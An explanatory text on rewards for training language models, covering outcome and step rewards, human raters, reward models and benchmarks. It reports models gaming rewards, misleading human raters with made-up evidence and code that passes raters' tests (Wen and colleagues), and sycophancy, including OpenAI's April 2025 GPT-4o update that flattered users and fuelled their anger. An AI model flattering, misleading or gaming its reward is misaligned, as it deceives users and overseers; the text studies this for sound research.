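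Training a language model on checked answers fits neither column well. The policy generates its own data, but it has already learned from a lot of text. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it finds a correct solution in 20 attempts on average, however many outputs are possible. Developers also don't have step rewards as informative as those in the second proof. If they could query an ideal model for the probability of every token, they could use that model directly.

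*DPO Meets PPO* also reports an experiment on Llama-3-8B that combined token rewards from a DPO-trained model with a smaller reward for the whole output, and used both in PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests general instruction following with another model as judge, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.5% with ordinary PPO to 27.0%. The method also matched PPO using an eighth of the data. As with PRIME, though, part of the gain may come from adding a second score for the whole output.

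Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data but see only outcomes. They give an algorithm that needs a number of attempts proportional to $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, and to a measure of how many different situations the possible policies can reach. They also construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on $d$ features of the situation. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of $d$ when the learner sees step rewards, but exponentially with $d$ when it sees only outcome rewards. Learning from outcomes alone can therefore be harder because of the form of the reward as well as the length of the task.

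Chen and colleagues also found that if a learner first fits a reward model to the outcomes and then explores as if that model were correct, in the worst case its new attempts never reveal the model's mistakes. Their method avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and being optimistic about untested possibilities.

A long proof, or a task with many actions, often succeeds only if every step succeeds. The reward is then the product of the step results, not their sum. Ren and Xie prove that in this case a learner with a fixed dataset may need a number of sequences proportional to $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when the data cover every state and action well. If each step in the data succeeds half the time, only one ten-step sequence in 1,024 succeeds, and about one 20-step sequence in a million, while all the others get the same label, 0.

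The severity of this problem depends on the starting model. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, 36% of 20-step attempts succeed and outcome rewards give plenty of signal, but at 50% per step almost no attempts succeed, so there is almost no signal. Outcome rewards can work well for a competent model and fail for a weaker one on the same task. Partial credit helps most on tasks that the model almost never completes.

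*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates how many labelled examples are needed to train a verifier, a model that learns to recognise correct solutions rather than write them. For solutions with $n$ steps, outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, because outcome labels don't show which step went wrong. That is 6.7 times as many at 20 steps and 21.7 times at 100. On MATH, the measured ratio was 4.8, compared with the 6.7 predicted for 20 steps. The estimate assumes that no step is redundant, and it doesn't account for the much lower cost of outcome labels.

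### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

When some policy $\mu$ finishes the solution from each point, a step's reward can be the resulting chance of success, which is the Q-function of $\mu$, or the change in that chance, which is its advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the total advantage gives the same best policy as maximising the original reward, whatever policy $\mu$ is. The reason is a known identity:

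$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The total advantage that $\pi$ collects equals the expected reward of $\pi$ minus the expected reward of $\mu$. The reward of $\mu$ does not depend on $\pi$, so subtracting it can't affect which policy is best.

Q-functions have no such guarantee. Suppose a solution has two steps. Method A always succeeds if the right second step follows, but $\mu$ takes that step only 10% of the time. Method B succeeds 60% of the time whatever the second step is.

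| | Q after step 1 | Q after step 2 | Total Q | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, right second step | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A policy that maximises total Q picks method B and fails 40% of the time. Both solutions have the same number of steps, so this is a separate problem from padding. Total Q counts the first estimate in full, even though that estimate reflects how badly $\mu$ would have continued. With advantages, the early estimate cancels, and the totals are 0.6 for method B and 1.0 for the other method, each minus the starting chance of success. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the policy that maximises total Q loses at least a third of the achievable reward.

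The guarantee for advantages applies when a step gets credit for all the advantages that follow it, but Setlur and colleagues assign credit differently. It also assumes good estimates, and the possible loss grows with both the estimation error and the number of steps.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Its steps are harder to mark than those of a calculation. Opening the wrong file, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible way to find the right one. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from how the task turned out.

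An agent that maximises its total step reward can still achieve the best final outcome even if the scores of individual actions are wrong. The condition, given in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), is that at every point, every action that leads to the highest total step reward also leads to the best outcome.

Suppose an agent has up to ten actions to book a train ticket, and each action that runs without an error, including the booking, earns 0.2. Booking the ticket ends the task. Nine searches and a booking earn 2.0, but so do ten searches, so an agent can earn the maximum reward without booking a ticket. If the booking page also rejects one request in ten, nine searches followed by a booking attempt earn 1.98 on average, and the best policy under the step rewards never books. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the rewards it adds sum to the same total however the task ends.

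Training a judge on final results is also less reliable for agents, because the result often doesn't reflect whether the steps were sound. An agent can recover from a bad action and still succeed, which may partly explain why TIPS helped less with tool use than with mathematics.

### Supervising the process for safety

Some researchers prefer step rewards for reasons other than accuracy. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback otherwise. A policy rewarded only for results may find strategies that people cannot understand, or may interfere with how those results are measured. For example, an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction could steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rating each action by itself removes this incentive, and MONA is a later training method based on this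 idea.

Lightman and colleagues add that step supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Step supervision gave better results than outcome supervision in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, so they described its tax as negative. But they tested only the selection of mathematics solutions and did not know whether the result would hold elsewhere.

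The argument also depends on the written steps showing how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that they may not, since most of the computation happens inside the network. The main objection is that rewarding the written reasoning, called the chain of thought, may teach a model to write what its graders score highly, making the reasoning less candid. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought.

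## Human raters as the source of reward

People can judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging or an explanation suits a beginner. But reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can make. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had at most 60,000 human comparisons for their two million outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid raters $1.50 or $3 for a three-minute judgment, depending on whether it was correct. At that speed and those rates, judging two million outputs would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year, and cost $3 million to $6 million. The policy also changes after every batch, so training would have to keep stopping to wait for the raters. RLHF therefore relies on a reward model.

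### Forms of human judgment

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors did three kinds of work for the InstructGPT project. They wrote example replies for supervised fine-tuning, ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt to provide data for the reward model, and scored replies from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models. Ranking is efficient because a contractor who ranks nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons after reading the prompt only once.

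A rater can also correct a bad reply. The correction shows what a better reply looks like, but writing it takes longer than rating the reply, and it isn't itself a reward. Developers can use it as a training example or record it as preferred to the original. Chatbot users also judge replies when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. These clicks cost the developer almost nothing and concern real tasks, but they come only from users who choose to click, and they don't show why a user liked or disliked a reply.

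Comparisons became standard because people are bad at giving consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments, and their tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. One rater may give a reply a 4 where another gives it a 3, but this doesn't matter when each rater only compares two replies. Training doesn't need a common scale across prompts either, since only differences within a prompt affect the expected update.

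Choosing the better of two replies doesn't show how much better it is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore gave raters six options, from one reply being much better to the other being much better, and asked for a short written reason. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both scores and comparisons, with 25 judgments on each pair of replies, to capture the spread of opinion.

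### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

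For 72.6% agreement, this gives 0.226/0.5 = 0.45. Newer datasets show similar levels of agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on a sample of 300 prompts.

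Wang and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.89, using a version that counts large disagreements more heavily. They collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which those three still differed widely. This selection raises agreement by itself. If five people choose between two replies by tossing coins, at least three always agree, so keeping those three gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker with six options, but 0.89 is still weak evidence of how often raters agreed before this selection. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated the same kind of kappa without removing disagreements. It was 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 0.27 for another dataset, MultiPref.

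*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit on how well any model can predict their choices, but the real limit is higher. If 83% of experts preferred the more popular report in every pair, two experts would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, while a model that always picked the more popular report would agree with a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

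### Carelessness, hard questions and different values

Raters may disagree because someone was careless, because the question was hard or because their values differ. Careless errors average out when more people judge each pair of responses, and more time or expertise helps with hard questions, but neither remedy removes a difference in values.

Individual raters are sometimes inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Few people's values change in three days, so carelessness or difficult comparisons probably explain most of these reversals. However, the sample is small.

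Quality control appears to help. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), developers removed raters they did not trust and kept the three most similar judgments, which raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71. Part of that gain must come from the selection effect described above. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by contrast, leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help. The researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. After discussing comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests they had missed things in the text, although discussion can also make people conform.

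Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which raters preferred different replies, leaving out those where every preference was slight. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then examined samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
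| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Some researchers conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect personal preferences rather than mistakes. But two replies nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless choice can be mistaken for a preference about one of these.

Asking raters for their reasons doesn't settle what influenced their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies. Four times per person, the page after a choice showed the rejected reply, labelled it as the chosen one and asked the person to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One praised the accuracy of a reply they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The result shows that people readily give reasons for choices they never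 made, but not that their original choices were careless, because the swap came afterwards. This weakens a finding in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), where only 5.9% of raters' written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors linked to flattery or agreement. The study attributes these low figures to its instructions to raters, but raters may not know what influenced them.

The developer's instructions also shape the values that raters apply. InstructGPT's developers told raters to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

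### What happens when two groups share one reward

Suppose 60% of raters like short replies. They rank a short reply first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% like detail and rank the medium reply first, the long one second and the short one last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the replies win these shares of their comparisons:

| Reply | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
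|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives each reply one score and has no information about who judged it. It scores the medium reply highest, although 60% of raters prefer the short one. The average in the last column is called the Borda count, after a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, if the data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. Without the long reply, the short one would have come first, so the ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies the developer collected.

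Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like short replies falsely claimed to prefer long replies to medium ones, the medium reply's average would drop to 40% and the short reply would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Its replies can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the mention makes each high-income student 1 point worse off and each low-income student 10 points better off. If 80% of users have high incomes, the mention raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of users prefer a reply without it, so that reply's fitted reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. That gap would be the same if low-income students gained 1,000 points.

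Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of replies from raters' comparisons of them, even with unlimited data. Numerical scores could recover it, but only if everyone used the same scale and answered honestly. They also warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Random errors are a smaller problem, because comparisons generally still rank replies by average benefit if the errors follow the same distribution for every reply.

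Researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. The reward model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply for 52.4% of these prompts, the one trained on the harmlessness data for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply and used the low end of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

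### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters tend to favour some qualities that nobody intends to reward. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive or long, or that agreed with them. Ziegler and colleagues trained models that summarised articles largely by copying whole sentences, and raters preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. Some raters apparently checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

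Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

Training can greatly amplify a slight bias in raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the agreeable reply higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.20/0.1}$, about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

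### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training can mislead people about facts. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. The rewards for the reading task came from models of human judgment. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

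They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
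|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points when the reward came from general chatbot preferences. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less.

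The raters had only three minutes, too little time to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, and even before the model was trained, their judgments of the reading answers were only slightly more accurate than chance. The results therefore apply best when people can't check what they approve.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also cast doubt on the training in a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which reports major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, although they did not repeat the part with human raters. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Some trained models in the original study still fooled its raters more often, but the study's numbers are a poor guide to how much ordinary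 RLHF would lead models to mislead people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

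According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, an honest reply might score 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.7. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.57 to 0.43. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.52 to 0.48.

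OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward, so it was likely to miss the same fault. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

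OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

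### What people supply that other sources do not

Developers judge other sources of reward by human standards. They usually test a reward model by how often it picks the reply that people preferred. Human judgment also exposed the mistakes that raters made under a time limit in the study by Wen and colleagues, because other people, working without that limit, had settled the correct answers and written thorough tests.

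People can also judge kinds of output that a reward model was not trained on. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarising policy with a reward model that they kept updating with new human comparisons as the policy changed. They trained a second policy with a reward model based only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. Raters preferred the first policy 71% of the time, and the second often produced inaccurate summaries. Continuing to collect comparisons made little difference for simpler tasks, such as writing in a cheerful tone.

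As models take on harder work, fewer people can judge it. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. They required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models. Wen and colleagues paid students $1 to $9 to judge one program. At that rate, three judgments on each of the 8,857 coding pairs in Wang and colleagues' dataset would cost about $27,000 to $239,000, and experienced engineers may charge more. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest language models.

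## Reward models trained on human preferences

In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two replies people would choose.

### From comparisons to a score

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot, describes how the company collected human preferences. Raters wrote a prompt, saw two replies from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was on a four-level scale. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. If each took three minutes, the work would total about 70,000 hours, or about 35 people working full time for a year.

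A reward model starts as a language model. At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with one that returns a single number. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that the new layer usually reads the hidden state at the last token, when the network has processed the whole reply. Meta built its reward models from copies of its chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy might give high scores to invented facts.

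The new layer has random weights at first, so developers fit it to the comparisons. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by it gives

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

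where $r_i$ is the score. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, written $\sigma$ for short. Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the reply with the higher score, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

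The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores higher by 1, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen reply scores lower by 1. Training on a comparison raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. Suppose the gap is 1 and 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring reply. Each of their choices widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and each choice by the other 27% narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so the two effects cancel. The fitted gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the higher-scoring reply over the other.

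If raters always agree about a pair of responses, training can keep widening the gap between their scores. Developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting, or fitting the particular examples instead of the general pattern. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass can help. Eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had gone through the comparisons twice.

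Developers have also tried changing the loss. Meta subtracted a margin from the gap before applying $\sigma$, with a larger margin when the rater had called one reply much better. If 73% of raters choose the same reply and every choice has a margin of 1, the fitted gap is about 1.65 instead of 1, the log odds it would equal without a margin. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

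The last step before training the policy is to normalise the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted them so that human-written summaries averaged 0. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes another method, which subtracts the average score of each training batch and divides by the standard deviation. A batch with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 7 would become −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. This keeps the scores in the same order but makes the updates more stable. The reward model then scores every output that the policy writes. Scoring an output takes one pass through the reward model, whereas writing it takes one pass through the policy for each token.

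### What a score means

A reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with scores for other replies to the same prompt. If one reply scores 4.2 and another scores 3.2, the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose the first.

The formula also assumes that the score gaps between replies add up. If reply A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, so 88% of raters should choose A over C. Real raters may not be this consistent, in which case training produces the scores that best fit their choices overall.

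The comparisons record only which reply raters prefer, so both replies can be bad. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the two replies are "1987" and "1887", both wrong. If 88% of raters choose "1987" as the smaller mistake, the fitted gap between the two rewards is 2. A clear, correct reply to another question might beat a rambling, correct one by the same margin. If the policy only ever writes those two dates, training makes it write "1987" more and more often. The right answer, 1989, can earn a higher reward only if the policy sometimes writes it.

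Such pairs are common in real data. In Meta's safety comparisons, both replies were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the chosen reply was safe in 18%. These figures come from a separate safety label that Meta asked raters to provide, which ordinary comparisons don't include. The loss doesn't require a reward model to learn absolute quality, but the model may still learn something about it, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts and features such as accuracy matter for many of them.

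Malik and colleagues included a test of whether score gaps reflect real differences in quality. It uses questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" scores 3 and "brown" scores 2. Both correct answers outscore the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than that between "green" and "brown". Training with these scores would do more to make the policy always say "red" than to stop it from saying "brown".

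A reward model also scores replies to prompts unlike any in its training data, with no sign that these scores are unreliable. A model trained on everyday conversations might score two mathematical proofs by their length or layout. Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, on several sets of human comparisons. The model predicted 75.7% of choices correctly on one public set, but only 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness comparisons and 43.8% on its safety comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's own reward models reached only 63.2% and 64.5% on these two sets, partly because the replies in many pairs were close in quality. Its safety model predicted 94.3% of choices correctly for safety pairs in which raters had called one reply significantly better, and 55.3% for those in which they saw almost no difference.

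Reward models transfer better between similar tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (66.9%). But the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

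### When the policy outgrows the data

Even if the prompts stay the same, the policy's replies change during training, so the reward model can end up scoring text unlike the text it was trained on. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. The policy moves towards text with high scores, including text that scores highly only because the reward model is wrong about it. If training against a fixed reward model continues for too long, the real quality of the outputs can fall while the score keeps rising.

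Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on which language model wrote the replies it was trained on. A reward model trained on pairs of replies from other language models ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. One trained on the policy's own pairs ranked 66% of those correctly and 63% of the pairs from other models.

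The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times in a single run. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new final layer and trained it for one pass through all the comparisons collected so far. If the raters fell behind, policy training had to wait. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the team identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices had already influenced the reward model. The benefit is also somewhat uncertain, because raters preferred the policy trained with updates 71% of the time according to the study's introduction, but 64% according to its results table.

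Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches. Developers keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy, then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. Meta collected comparisons every week and trained five successive versions of its chatbot. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without comparisons of the latest version's outputs.

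Training a language model on human preferences takes a lot of labor and computing. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. If that trend held, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons.

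### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the reply that people chose. *Llama 2* claimed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chatbot, but later work has shown that accuracy alone isn't enough to ensure one.

Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning depends on the distances between them. They measure these distances by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the mean reward, over the outputs that the policy writes for a prompt. If each output has its own logit $z_y$, the policy-gradient rule gives

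$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the mean reward. The change is small for an output that the policy rarely writes, because its probability is small. It is also small for a common output whose reward is close to the mean. If all common outputs have similar rewards, there is almost nothing left to learn from.

Suppose the policy writes replies A and B about equally often and almost never writes gibberish. B is better than A, and both are better than gibberish. The table shows two possible reward models.

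| | Score for B | Score for A | Score for gibberish | Pairs in the right order | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.51 | 0.50 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 |
| Less accurate model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The policy learns to write B from the less accurate model 100 times as fast as from the more accurate one. The less accurate model's mistake about gibberish hardly matters, because the policy almost never writes any. GRPO would remove the difference in speed in this example, since it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

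Low variance makes the gradient small at the start, and Razin and colleagues prove that it also limits how fast the gradient can change, so the gradient doesn't grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true quality of the outputs as well as to the score, because the policy's parameters barely change.

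The experiment tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgment to define true quality. The other reward models were trained on different mixtures of comparisons, except for an altered copy of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but moved most of its scores closer together.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
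|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% |
| Reward model trained half on each kind | 0.56 | 64% |
| Reward model trained on other models' outputs | 0.31 | 59% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models even improved true quality faster than ArmoRM. With longer training, quality under the trained models levelled off sooner and could fall. Variance therefore mainly affects how fast the policy improves, while accuracy mainly affects how far it can improve before it starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

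After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation is partly a result of the design, which included only a handful of reward sources, among them the squeezed one, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's typical outputs and similar scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score, but not the best outputs.

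### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually use benchmarks to choose among existing reward models. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher, but it soon became less useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance by the language models trained with them.

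RewardBench 2 is harder than the first version, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing is right about 25% of the time. To check whether these scores predict practical results, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87.

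The benchmark scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different line of language models than the policy or had learned from different prompts. They therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

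The theory helps to explain this contrast. Picking the best of 16 replies uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The PPO comparison might not show the full effect of those gaps, because it reported the best result from any point in training, which hides differences in how quickly the models improved.

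More recent studies confirm that benchmark scores are a weak guide:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer replies. With one of 72 billion, the length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.
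- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.
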